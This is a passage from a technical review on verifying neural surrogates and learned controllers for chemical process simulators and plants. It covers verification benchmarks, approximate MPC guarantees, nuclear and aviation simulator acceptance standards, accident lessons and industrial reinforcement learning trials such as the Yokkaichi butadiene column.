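| Power-grid optimization | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 99% | 58% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 92% |
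| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 10% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. PyRAT proved 15 properties of the image classifier, all about changes to the pixels of a given photograph. It proved none of the 68 true properties of the drone network, which is about 500,000 times smaller. The drone properties cover broad sets of states, which probably leaves many more units undecided. Even the winner settled only 63% of a set of 60 problems, though the person who proposed the set had deliberately included very hard ones.

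Process surrogates usually have few inputs and wide operating ranges, so the lower rows are the better comparison. The collision-avoidance problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Most of these problems concern a single pass through a network. Sasaki (2026), reporting on a sister competition for control systems, contrasts these open-loop properties with the behaviour of a network in a closed loop. In a closed loop, a verifier has to pass a whole set of possible states through the controller and the plant model at every step, and any overestimate of the set in one step enlarges it in the next. The drone problems avoid this repetition by using a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the set point. If a verifier proves that this measure falls in one step from every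 state in a suitable region, the system must keep approaching the set point.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They found none from the runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An engineer should therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs and check important results with a second tool. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

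### Proving how close a surrogate is to its reference

A verifier can compare a surrogate with a reference model only if the reference also consists of equations the verifier can handle. Haddad and colleagues met this condition with a small reactor model in which networks replaced two reaction terms, each a product of a few variables. They used an optimizer to find the largest difference between the networks and the equations over all permitted concentrations and residence times, with rate constants up to 10% above or below their normal values. For networks of 45 to 180 nodes, this worst-case error generally fell as the networks grew.

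The permitted ranges included many combinations that could never occur in the reactor. When Haddad and colleagues searched only conditions that satisfied the mass balances and the design's minimum conversion and yield, the worst-case error was smaller. They applied these requirements first to the true outputs and then to the network's outputs, and took the larger of the two errors. Using the network's outputs alone could have hidden a bad network's errors, because those errors might make valid conditions look impossible and so exclude them from the search.

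Restricting the search in this way makes sense for design but less so for training, because a minimum yield is a target and an upset may well push the reactor below it. A proof for a training surrogate should exclude only physically impossible conditions.

The exact method also becomes much harder as the physics becomes more complicated. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that adding nonlinear physics to the mixed-integer search often makes it intractable. The paper also uses linear bounds, and includes the worst-case violation in training so that the network learns to reduce it. A full process simulator, which may contain thousands of equations, is harder still. For most process surrogates, engineers can therefore prove limits on the surrogate's output, but can only check how far it differs from the simulator at sampled points.

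### A network that imitates a predictive controller

Nonlinear MPC solves an optimization problem at every step, which can take too long. A network trained on the solutions can replace the controller and respond almost at once, but verifying it raises the same difficulty, because nonlinear MPC has no simple formula that a verifier could compare the network with. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) designed an MPC that tolerates a small error and then tested whether the network's error was small enough.

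Hertneck and colleagues treated the difference between the network's move and the MPC's move as a disturbance. Before any training, they chose a bound $\eta$ for it and designed a robust MPC that works despite any disturbance up to $\eta$. This controller plans with tightened limits, which leave more room for error at each later step. They proved that if the network's move stays within $\eta$ of the MPC's at every state the simulated plant visits, the plant respects its limits and settles close to the set point.

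Their example is a stirred-tank reactor whose state is its temperature and concentration, and the controller adjusts the coolant flow. The target is an unstable steady state, like the balance point at 350 K in the running example. In the model's scaled units, the coolant flow ranges from 0 to 2 and the tolerated error $\eta$ is 0.0051, or about 0.26% of that range. The controller plans 180 steps of 0.1 seconds, and by the end of the plan the tightening has moved each state limit inward by more than a quarter. An earlier robust design would have tolerated an error of at most $10^{-41}$, which no network could achieve.

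Hertneck and colleagues solved the MPC problem at 1.6 million points on a fine grid and trained a small network on the solutions. They then started 34,980 simulated runs from random states. A run passed only if the network stayed within $\eta$ of the MPC at every step until the reactor was close to its target. The pass rate was 99.87%, so about 45 runs failed. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a pass rate measured on $p$ independent runs is likely to be from the true rate. For 99% confidence, it gives a true pass rate of at least

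$$0.9987 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2\times 34{,}980}} \;=\; 0.9987 - 0.0087 \;=\; 0.990 .$$

Hertneck and colleagues therefore concluded, with 99% confidence, that the controller is stable and respects its limits for at least 99% of random starting states. The inequality is conservative, and an exact binomial calculation on the same results would raise that share to about 99.8%. A failed run isn't necessarily unsafe, because failure means only that the network's error exceeded the bound for which the proof holds.

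The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer. The network then computed each move in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC. The reactor model needs a new move every 0.1 seconds, so the network was fast enough, but the MPC as programmed would have been too slow.

Hertneck and colleagues counted whole runs instead of single states, which kept their samples independent and tested the closed loop directly. As with any random test, the 99% holds only for the distribution sampled, which in this case was starting states spread evenly over the region where the MPC has a solution. The guarantee also permits failure from one starting state in 100, which is far too many for a safety-critical function.

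### What has followed

Several groups adopted the statistical test. According to the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), later researchers used it for neural controllers of nonlinear processes such as a system of water tanks. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) checks stability and constraints directly in each simulated run. By default, a run earns half a point for stability and half a point for meeting the constraints, so an average score of 99% could mean that 2% of runs fail one of the two.

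Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, also fix the permitted error before training. If a sampled check fails, they enlarge the data set and retrain. Their proof assumes that the controller can measure the full state instantly and exactly. Soft sensors give only estimates, so the guarantee would have to allow for estimation error before it could apply to a plant that relies on them.

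A test on single states is weaker than a test on whole runs. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, derive a limit on how much worse a network's plan can be than the best plan if the plant is still to settle near its set point. They then use branch and bound and random samples to show that a network meets such a limit for most states. They acknowledge that this does not by itself establish stability, because the proof needs the limit to hold at every state in the region. There is therefore no guarantee of how the plant will behave after it reaches a state where the limit fails.

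Other researchers have tried to obtain guarantees that are certain rather than statistical. *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (2023) uses Hertneck's reactor and the same permitted error, but approximates the MPC with a kernel method that meets the error limit by construction. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, point out that this kind of kernel interpolation assumes a known limit on the complexity of the MPC's control law.

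Alsmeier and colleagues instead cover the operating region so densely with training points that the network has no room to go wrong between them. Their argument uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the network is within $\varepsilon_D$ of the MPC at every training point, and the constants of the MPC and the network are $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$. At a distance $r$ from the nearest training point, the error is at most $\varepsilon_D + (L_{\text{MPC}}+L_{\text{NN}})\,r$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, every state must therefore lie within

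$$r = \frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}}+L_{\text{NN}}} = \frac{0.05-0.01}{3.15+3.5} \approx 0.006$$

of a training point. The numbers come from their example, a reactor with four concentrations, in which the controller adjusts the feed. The permitted error of 0.05 is a tenth of the feed's range. Covering the region took 6.4 million points. In 100 simulated runs the largest error was 0.0009, far below the limit, and the network was about 35 times faster than the MPC.

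The number of points grows exponentially with the number of states. The MPC takes 21 milliseconds per solution on average, so 6.4 million points take about 37 hours. A process with eight states and the same spacing would need roughly the square of 6.4 million, or 41 trillion points, which would take about 27,000 years on the same computer. A distillation column model can have dozens of states, so this approach suits small units or heavily simplified models.

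An alternative is to check each control move while the plant is running. Cavalcante, Secchi and de Souza, in *A Surrogate Neural Network-Based Structure for Process Control*, trained a network to imitate a nonlinear MPC and added a small optimization step after it. This safety layer enforces the constraints and removes lasting deviations from the set point. On the van de Vusse reactor, a standard benchmark that is hard to control, the combination performed about as well as the MPC with less computation. The network imitates the MPC for only one set of tuning parameters, so operators can't retune it online. The researchers also write that the structure loses the MPC's ability to handle nonlinear dynamics directly, and they report no formal guarantee. Such a safety layer can guarantee that control moves stay within their limits, but whether it keeps temperature or composition within limits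 depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

### Errors that a proof inherits

A proof about a network inherits any error in the reference model or the specification. Even if a verifier proved that the running example's surrogate matches the clean-jacket simulator to within 1 K, the fouled plant would still run about 57 K hotter than predicted. The drone problems in VNN-COMP have the same weakness. To keep the problem simple, the proposers replaced the drone's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, so the stability proofs apply to a learned approximation of the drone. Hertneck and colleagues likewise simulated the reactor with the equations that the MPC uses for planning. Their allowance of 0.0051 covers the network's error but not any difference between those equations and a real reactor.

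A verifier checks only the properties that someone has written down, and that specification can be wrong. If the property limits only the error in the final steady temperature, a surrogate can satisfy it and still show a runaway ten seconds late, which matters a great deal to a trainee. If the verified region leaves out cold feed, the proof does not cover a cold start-up.

The best reply comes from robust control, which doesn't need an exact model. Alsmeier and colleagues write the plant's next state as the model's prediction plus an unknown disturbance $w$, with

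$$\lVert w \rVert \le L\,\varepsilon + \bar\nu .$$

The first term is the effect of the network's error, where $L$ is an upper bound on how strongly the controller's move affects the next state. The second is an allowance for everything else, including model error and measurement noise. If the real differences never exceed this allowance, the guarantee for the model also holds for the plant.

A larger allowance leaves the controller less room. In the four-concentration reactor, the allowance $\bar\nu$ is 0.001 mol/L per half-minute step, and the limits on each concentration are 0.40 mol/L apart. By the last step where those limits apply, the plan must stay about 0.05 mol/L inside them. If the allowance were ten times larger, the same formula would give a margin of about 0.18 mol/L on each side, leaving a band less than 0.05 mol/L wide. A design that includes corrective feedback in its predictions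 can often use smaller margins.

The reply also depends on the allowance being correct, which often has not been proved. Alsmeier and colleagues chose the value of 0.001 for a simulation rather than deriving it from a plant. They estimated the MPC's Lipschitz constant at 10,000 points, but the largest sampled value can be lower than the true maximum. Their theorem also requires each state to have a nearby training point in the same smooth part of the control law, a condition they did not check everywhere. The guarantee is therefore deterministic only if these estimates and assumptions hold.

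Plant records can mislead in the same way, because model error often grows during an upset. In the running example, a 10% loss of heat transfer makes the model's temperature wrong by about 0.17 K every two seconds when the tank is at 326 K and the coolant is at 301 K. If the tank reaches 380 K, the error rises to about 0.55 K. An error allowance based on normal operation would be less than a third of what the controller needs during a runaway.

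Engineers can use physical knowledge to set a better allowance. If inspections show that fouling never removes more than 20% of the heat transfer before the next cleaning, an engineer can require the guarantee to hold for every value in that range, as Haddad and colleagues did with their rate constants. This covers uncertainty in a known quantity, but not a process missing from the equations, such as boiling or a second reaction. Comparing predictions with measurements can reveal a wrong allowance, but in a fast runaway the warning may come too late for the controller to recover.

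## Acceptance tests for operator training simulators

Negative training happens when a trainee learns a response from the simulator that is wrong in the real plant. This can happen when the simulator shows behavior that the plant does not have or omits behavior that it does have.

Unrealistic simulator behavior may have contributed to the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in 2001. After take-off from New York, the aircraft met turbulence from another jet, and the copilot swung the rudder from side to side until the tail fin broke off. The crash killed 265 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that elements of the airline's training had contributed. In one simulator exercise, the program rolled the aircraft steeply and briefly suppressed its response to the controls. The board concluded that this could have given the copilot an exaggerated idea of such turbulence and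 taught him control movements that would have very different effects in a real aircraft.

The best-known case of missing behavior is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. Water escaped and the pressure fell, but steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose. The operators thought the high level meant there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

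The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that nobody had programmed the training simulator to show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. A similar valve failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had produced that combination 18 months earlier, so the information existed. The simulator was one of many causes, and the commission also criticized the procedures, the control room, the companies and the regulator.

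A neural surrogate could easily reproduce this error. In ordinary operation, water entering the pressurizer compresses the steam above it, so level and pressure tend to rise together. A network trained only on data from ordinary operation would learn that association, and so would the trainees who use it.

### The nuclear standard

The American Nuclear Society published the first edition of its simulator standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. The revised standard is the most explicit model for accepting a training simulator. A draft by Elliott (1980), in *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training*, called for at least 75 malfunctions, including large and small leaks that bring the coolant to its boiling point. Elliott managed training at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the Three Mile Island reactor and ran the simulator used to train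 the reactor's operators.

The draft also set numerical criteria. A certification report by the South Texas Project (1991), a nuclear plant, reproduced the 1985 edition of the standard, including its numerical criteria, clause by clause and judged the plant's own simulator against each clause. Values are "critical" if operators must watch them continuously to run the plant by hand or if they feed the safety systems.

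| Test | 1980 draft | 1985 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Critical values, such as reactor power and coolant temperature | Within 2% of the plant | Within 2%, without detracting from training |
| Other displayed values | Within 10%, or without detracting from training | Within 10%, and without detracting from training |
| Stability at steady full power | Drift of at most 2% in an hour | The same |
| Main mass and energy balances | Satisfied | Satisfied |
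| Transients | Right direction, size and timing, within the laws of physics | Right direction, within the laws of physics |
| Alarms and automatic actions | The same as the plant's | The same as the plant's |

The 1985 edition is stricter than the draft about minor values but more lenient about transients. If the pressure in a simulated accident fell at half the true rate, the simulator would fail Elliott's test but could pass the 1985 one. Both versions also apply any limits that a plant's own start-up tests set for a transient, but those tests do not include major accidents. The change was probably made because few plants have records of a serious accident to compare with the simulation. The 1985 edition instead allows comparison with a "best estimate" of how the plant would behave. It warns against basing this estimate on the plant's safety analysis, because safety analysts deliberately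 make pessimistic assumptions.

The alarm test partly compensates for this. An alarm that sounds in the plant but not in the simulator counts as a failure, even if only a small difference in temperature or pressure caused the mismatch. But the 1985 wording does not specify how closely the timing of the alarms must match.

The South Texas results show how uneven the criteria can be in practice. Below half power, the simulator's feedwater and steam flows missed their tolerance by 0.1%, and the staff added this to the briefing before each session. Much more seriously, they also reported that the simulator could not correctly reproduce a lasting leak from the top of the pressurizer, the kind that began the Three Mile Island accident 12 years earlier. The simulated pressure fell as it should but did not recover after the operators restored water and cooling. The staff planned to correct this in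 a software upgrade. Until then, trainees could practise the start of such a leak but not the whole recovery.

For smaller faults, the staff tagged the affected instruments, told trainees about the differences and ran each exercise in advance to find problems. These measures would also suit a surrogate, but they work only for errors that someone has already found.

Pacific Gas & Electric's *Diablo Canyon Simulator Four Year Certification Report* (1997) lists ten transients that staff ran on the simulator every year. In one, a stuck-open pressurizer valve slowly lowered the pressure until the coolant reached its boiling point, with the high-pressure emergency cooling disabled. The others included the loss of all feedwater pumps, the loss of all coolant pumps, and the largest possible pipe break combined with a loss of outside power. Staff also checked the simulator's stability each year at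 50%, 75% and 100% power, and spread tests of a longer list of malfunctions over four years.

### Warning the instructor

The 1985 edition requires a warning to the instructor when the simulation approaches its limits, to avoid negative training. The limits are events "beyond the implemented model or known plant behavior". The edition lists four conditions to consider: containment pressure above its design limit, coolant pressure above its design limit, fuel temperatures that indicate gross fuel failure, and a combination of coolant pressure and temperature that indicates large pockets of steam. The South Texas Project used a monitoring light and tested that each condition switched it on. The edition also accepts administrative controls instead of an automatic alarm.

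This requirement was new in 1985. Elliott's draft has no such clause, and the contents list of the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for use in Operator Training* (1981) doesn't include one. The standard has covered the subject ever since, and the 2018 edition (American Nuclear Society, 2019) has both a requirement and a test under the heading "Limits of simulation".

Most of the 1985 conditions are extreme values of a single measurement. Such limits suit a first-principles model, which usually remains plausible until something melts, bursts or boils in a way the model does not include. A surrogate can leave its validity domain even when every measurement is within its normal range, so it needs an out-of-domain detector to trigger the warning.

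### Testing the exercises

The 1998 edition introduced scenario-based testing, which checks the simulator on the exercises trainees will face. Before using an exercise for training or an examination, staff run it and record the key values, alarms and automatic actions. People who know the plant well then judge whether each value moved in the expected direction and whether any alarm was missing or unexpected.

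The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said in answers to the industry in 2003 and 2004 that many plants had not set adequate criteria or evaluated their results properly. The NRC also questioned whether old exercises could count as tests, because instructors had written them to assess operators and had assumed that the simulator behaved like the plant. It accepted that detailed comparisons of curves are impractical deep into an emergency procedure. Scenario tests could replace some malfunction tests, but not the steady-state and transient tests.

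The NRC does not require a new test when an instructor makes a minor change to an exercise, such as adjusting a starting condition slightly. That is reasonable for a model whose behavior changes smoothly, but some plants have sharp thresholds. In the cooled reactor, a difference of one kelvin can turn a safe start-up into a runaway, so a surrogate could pass the tested exercise and still give the wrong outcome in a slight variation of it.

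The 1985 edition also requires the simulator to behave realistically whether the trainee acts correctly, acts improperly or does nothing. Scenario tests usually follow the plant's procedures, so they cover little of what a confused trainee might do. To test a surrogate, engineers could add runs in which a program opens and closes valves at random or at the wrong time, and compare the surrogate's results with the simulator's.

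The NRC's answers also cover replacing one model with another, as when a surrogate replaces a first-principles simulator. The plant must validate the new model before anyone trains on it. If the two models disagree, the plant must find out which is right, using engineering analysis if there are no plant data. If the old model was wrong, the plant must determine how far its errors affected operator training and retrain operators if necessary.

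### How binding the standard is

The US Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear plants to correct modelling errors in their training simulators and to keep each test result for four years or until a new result replaces it, according to FindLaw's *Simulation facilities* (2025). The simulator standard is voluntary. The NRC endorses particular editions of it as an acceptable way to meet the rules, but a plant can use another method if it shows how that method meets them, according to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*.

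In April 2026, the NRC published a draft guide that endorses the 2018 edition, open for comment until May 15, according to PRIA's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026). Compliance with the guide would generally remain voluntary. An earlier version of the draft, the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022), endorsed the 2009 edition.

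The 2018 edition no longer contains fixed lists of malfunctions and transients. The American Nuclear Society explains that many of the listed events did not apply to new reactor designs, and that a separate list for each design would be unwieldy. Each plant now chooses its events by analysing its design and its operators' training needs. Chemical plants differ from one another even more than reactors do, so a standard for their simulators would probably need the same approach.

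### How flight simulators show their limits

Aviation rules do more to show the instructor where a model can be trusted. In 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration extended Part 60, its regulation for flight simulators, to full stalls and to recovery from upsets, in which an aircraft reaches an extreme attitude. Data on these conditions are scarce because pilots rarely meet them and test pilots explore them only with caution.

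A stall depends mainly on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side, also matters in an upset. The simulator's operator must declare the range of both angles in which the aerodynamic model is valid for training. For stall training, the angle-of-attack range must extend at least 10 degrees beyond the angle that identifies the stall. A pilot who has experienced stalls in the aircraft or a similar one also judges whether the simulator behaves realistically.

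During an upset exercise, the instructor's screen must show the aircraft's angle of attack and sideslip angle in real time against the model's validation envelope. The envelope is divided into regions by strength of evidence. Flight tests support the innermost, and wind-tunnel measurements or calculations support the next. Beyond these two regions, the simulator extrapolates, sometimes linearly, as a ReLU network does. The screen also shows the pilot's control movements and the aircraft's operating limits, so the instructor can see whether a recovery that looked successful would have overstressed a real aircraft.

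A chemical plant could use a similar display. For the cooled reactor, the axes might be tank temperature and coolant temperature. Plant records would cover the inner region and simulator runs the middle one, and everything outside would be extrapolation. The display would keep the surrogate's two gaps separate, because nobody has checked the simulator against the plant in the middle region. With many inputs, a two-dimensional plot would hide some departures from these regions, so the screen would also need to show the score from an out-of-domain detector.

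### Chemical plants and refineries

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were starting up a distillation tower and filled it far above its normal level. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the level instrument covered only the bottom few metres of a tower about 50 metres tall. Once liquid had covered the instrument completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density, so it fell slowly as the liquid warmed and became less dense, even though the tower was still filling. The board recommended that the refinery train its operators to recognize and handle abnormal situations, "including the use of simulators or similar training tools".

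A simulator would help with such an event only if it reproduced both the tower and the misleading instrument. Plant records would be a poor source of training data. In most of the earlier start-ups that the board reviewed, operators had also filled the tower above the instrument's range, so the records contained the false reading and not the true level. A surrogate trained on them might predict the reading accurately, but it could not show an instructor how full the tower was. Engineers would need a first-principles model of both the tower and the instrument to generate the missing data.

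No fidelity standard comparable to ANSI/ANS-3.5 appears to bind refineries or chemical plants. The US process safety management rule requires employers to train operators, check that they understood the training and repeat it at least every three years. It does not require a simulator or set an accuracy requirement for one. Accuracy is therefore left to the contract between the plant and the simulator's supplier, who normally test the simulator together before and after delivery.

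A buyer can write the nuclear criteria into that contract. A simulator document from JEA, an electricity company in Florida, sets performance criteria for steady-state operation, transient operation and simulator operating limits, the same three headings as in the 1985 nuclear standard. The International Society of Automation also publishes voluntary functional requirements for simulators of fossil-fuel power plants.

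Surrogates are already entering training systems without such a standard. Severinsen and colleagues tested their geothermal preheater by comparing steady states with simulated data, so their tests are relevant only to the steady-state nuclear criteria. In South Korea, developers built neural surrogates into a training system to predict the consequences of accidents. A surrogate of that kind needs a description of the accident, such as the leak rate, and any error in that description affects its predictions. If the process model underestimates the pressure in a vessel, even a perfect consequence model will predict too small a release. An acceptance test should therefore run the whole chain, from the operator's action to the predicted harm.

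### The nuclear tests applied to the cooled reactor

Suppose engineers train a surrogate of the cooled reactor only on normal operation, when the tank never exceeds 335 K. Within that range, the surrogate matches the simulator perfectly. Above 335 K, it extrapolates the reaction rate in a straight line, using the correct slope at 335 K. An alarm sounds at 355 K, and the safety system trips the reactor at 365 K. The table shows the results of six tests, with the trip disabled so that the temperatures can develop fully.

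| Test | Simulator | Surrogate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady state with coolant at 300 K | 324 K | 324 K | Pass |
| The same state for an hour | No change | No change | Pass |
| Steady-state heat balance | Satisfied | Satisfied | Pass |
| Coolant raised from 300 to 305 K | Climbs past 378 K, alarm and trip | Peaks near 347 K and settles at 343 K, no alarm or trip | Right direction, wrong size, alarm test failed |
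| Start-up at 342 K with unreacted feed and coolant at 290 K | Runs away, alarm and trip | Warms by less than 0.5 K, then cools | Fail |
| Loss of coolant flow | Runs away, alarm and trip | Cannot run the test | Fail |

The surrogate passes every steady-state test, but the change in coolant temperature is the only transient it gets partly right. The tank temperature rises, as the 1985 edition requires, and the response does not obviously violate any law of physics. Without the alarm test, the surrogate could pass this exercise, and trainees would learn that coolant at 305 K warms the tank somewhat and that the tank temperature then stays steady.

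The hour-long stability test can also miss important errors, because the reactor tends to return to balance at the steady state of 324 K. If the surrogate adds an error of 0.01 K every two seconds, the total error levels off at about 0.25 K and the surrogate passes easily. The same error would grow quickly near the unstable steady state, so a stability test should include the conditions in which the plant itself is hardest to keep steady.

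The loss of coolant flow fails for a different reason. None of the surrogate's three inputs represents the coolant flow or the condition of the jacket, so the instructor cannot introduce the fault. The 1985 edition requires a malfunction's severity to be adjustable where the operators' response depends on it. In a surrogate, each such malfunction needs its own input and training data that cover its full range of severity. Engineers have to choose the malfunctions before they generate the data, because adding a new one later requires retraining.

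Percentage tolerances work badly for the reactor's temperatures because they depend on the temperature scale. Two per cent of 350 K is 7 K, but 2% of the same temperature in Celsius, 77 °C, is only 1.5 °C. With coolant at 305 K, the surrogate's prediction of 343 K is within 10% of the simulator's only steady state, 378 K, despite being 35 K too low. The 2018 nuclear standard has an appendix on applying its tolerances, with a table of temperature ranges. The simplest approach for the reactor would be to set the tolerance in kelvin and make it tighter near the thresholds for runaway. The contract should also specify how far the times of alarms and trips may differ, since the 1985 criteria do not.

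A surrogate must also pass some practical tests that are easier for a first-principles model. The 1985 edition requires that instructors be able to freeze an exercise and start from at least ten stored conditions, with room for 20. If the surrogate is a network with memory, such as an LSTM, the program must store the network's internal state, which has no direct physical meaning, along with the temperatures and flows. Otherwise, the same exercise could develop differently after a restart.

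If engineers have a reliable simulator, they can repair most of these failures by simulating runaways, start-ups and cooling faults and retraining the surrogate on the results. They then need new test runs, and they still need evidence from the plant. The 2009 edition of the nuclear standard added post-event testing, in which staff compare the simulator with records of a real event at the plant. A chemical plant could do the same after every trip or upset by starting the surrogate from the recorded conditions and applying the actions the operators took. Such events are rare, but they provide evidence from the conditions in which plant data are scarcest.

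## Trials and operating records in real plants

Only a test in the working plant captures both the surrogate's own error and the simulator's, along with the effects of sticking valves, faulty sensors and operators who intervene. Engineers usually hand over control in stages to avoid risking an accident during the test.

### Commissioning in stages

The first test is replay, in which engineers feed past plant data to the model and compare its predictions with what happened next, or compare the moves a controller would have made with those the operators made. Replay costs little, can cover years of operation and exposes gross errors, such as moves in the wrong direction. But it cannot show what a different move would have done. If operators held the reactor's coolant at 300 K and the controller would have set it to 302 K, the next reactor temperature in the record is still the result of 300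 K.

In shadow mode, the model runs beside the plant on live data without acting. This reveals faults that do not appear in cleaned records, such as a frozen sensor, late data or a slow calculation, but it does not show what would have happened if the plant had made a different control move. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. If a safety monitor makes the car brake, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to simulate what would have happened otherwise. A plant engineer who uses the simulator to judge a shadow controller's moves is relying on the same model that needs checking.

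In the advisory stage, the model recommends settings and operators enter the ones they accept. The recommendations now affect the plant, so engineers can compare the predicted effects with the actual ones. However, operators reject the worst recommendations, so a good record at this stage is partly due to their judgment. Engineers should log every rejected recommendation and the reason for it.

Next, the model controls the plant directly, within tight limits on its settings and on the size of each move. Oscillations and conflicts with other control loops can appear for the first time at this stage. If none appear, engineers widen the limits step by step, which takes the plant into conditions for which the model may have had little data.

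In the cooled reactor, the simulator's error grows as the limits widen. Suppose again that fouling has cut the jacket's heat transfer by 10% and the simulator assumes a clean jacket. The tank settles 2.4 K hotter than predicted with coolant at 290 K, 3.1 K hotter at 295 K, 4.5 K hotter at 298 K and 5.7 K hotter at 299 K. With coolant just under 300 K, the cool steady state disappears and the reactor runs away. The growing error is the only warning of this, so engineers should decide in advance how large an error will stop the trial. They also shouldn't take the final limit from the simulator, because its threshold for runaway is about 3 K too high for the fouled plant.

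### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented trial took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional controllers had not managed this, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplied the reinforcement learning controller, sponsored the coverage. Nearly all the public evidence comes from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa.

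The controller learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions on a simulator and gradually favours those that score higher. Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), uses kernel functions rather than a deep neural network to represent what it has learned. The trial is therefore evidence about learned controllers and how to commission them, but only indirectly about neural networks.

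According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies built the simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. They replayed past operating data, including periods with problems, to see what the controller would have done. They also ran the controller on live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. Sakura added that operators then spent six months entering the accepted settings by hand. When the controller began controlling the valves, rule-based limits restricted its moves. The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown system stayed in place, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time.

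The controller ran the column for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. According to Sakura, there was no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. But in Yokogawa's case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected. A log that lists only takeovers would omit these calls.

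ENEOS Materials adopted the controller permanently in 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that in about a year of operation, the controller coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and cut steam use by 40%. That reduction is relative to the steam used when operators controlled the liquid level manually, not to the plant's total energy use. Sakura reported more than four years of operation without problems related to the model.

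The companies' accounts differ on whether this was all one model. One benefit listed in the 2023 announcement is that the same model could stay in use after the plant's maintenance shutdown and modifications. According to the case study, however, a new version "with even higher stability" began operation in April 2022, after that shutdown. Perhaps the old model could have stayed in use but the engineers chose to improve it. The 840 hours and the later years of operation seem to belong to different versions, so their total may not be the operating time of a single model.

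### Gas treatment in Saudi Arabia and a standard product

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated FKDPP controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports that it trained the controllers on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the existing control system in three phases, so that the plant's safety functions still applied. It claims that the controllers cut amine and steam use by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%, and greatly reduced manual intervention.

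These are initial results, and according to the announcement a detailed evaluation is still under way. The announcement does not give the length of the trial, the number of times operators took over or the amount of acid gas left in the product. The last figure would be especially useful because the remaining hydrogen sulphide was much harder to predict than the flows in the surrogate of the Italian refinery's amine unit, and because a controller can easily save amine and steam by cleaning the gas less thoroughly.

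Until recently, each installation was a special project. Yokogawa's press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) states that version R7.02 of the company's CENTUM control system went on sale on November 19, 2026, with AI functions as standard. Le Fil IA's machine-written news summary, *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), reports that the learned controller runs as a block inside the same field controller as the ordinary control loops, and that operators supervise it from their usual screens. The summary also describes a soft sensor, run on a separate station, that estimates product quality and shows how much each measurement contributed to the estimate.

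This makes a learned controller much easier to install, but each plant still needs its own model and trial, so validation is no easier. It also puts the learned controller and basic control in one piece of hardware, so they do not count as independent layers of protection. The contributions that the soft sensor displays can help an engineer find a faulty measurement, but they do not show whether the estimate is right.

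The slides of Yokogawa's *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026) list decisions with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each action, "on the loop" that a person supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" that a person does neither. The Yokkaichi column has reached the second level, and Yokogawa's plans go further.

### Learned controllers and surrogates inside MPC

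Yokogawa's controllers needed a process model only while they were learning. In operation, they turn measurements directly into valve moves. AspenTech's bounded-gain polymer controllers instead run a surrogate inside model predictive control (MPC), which uses it at every step.

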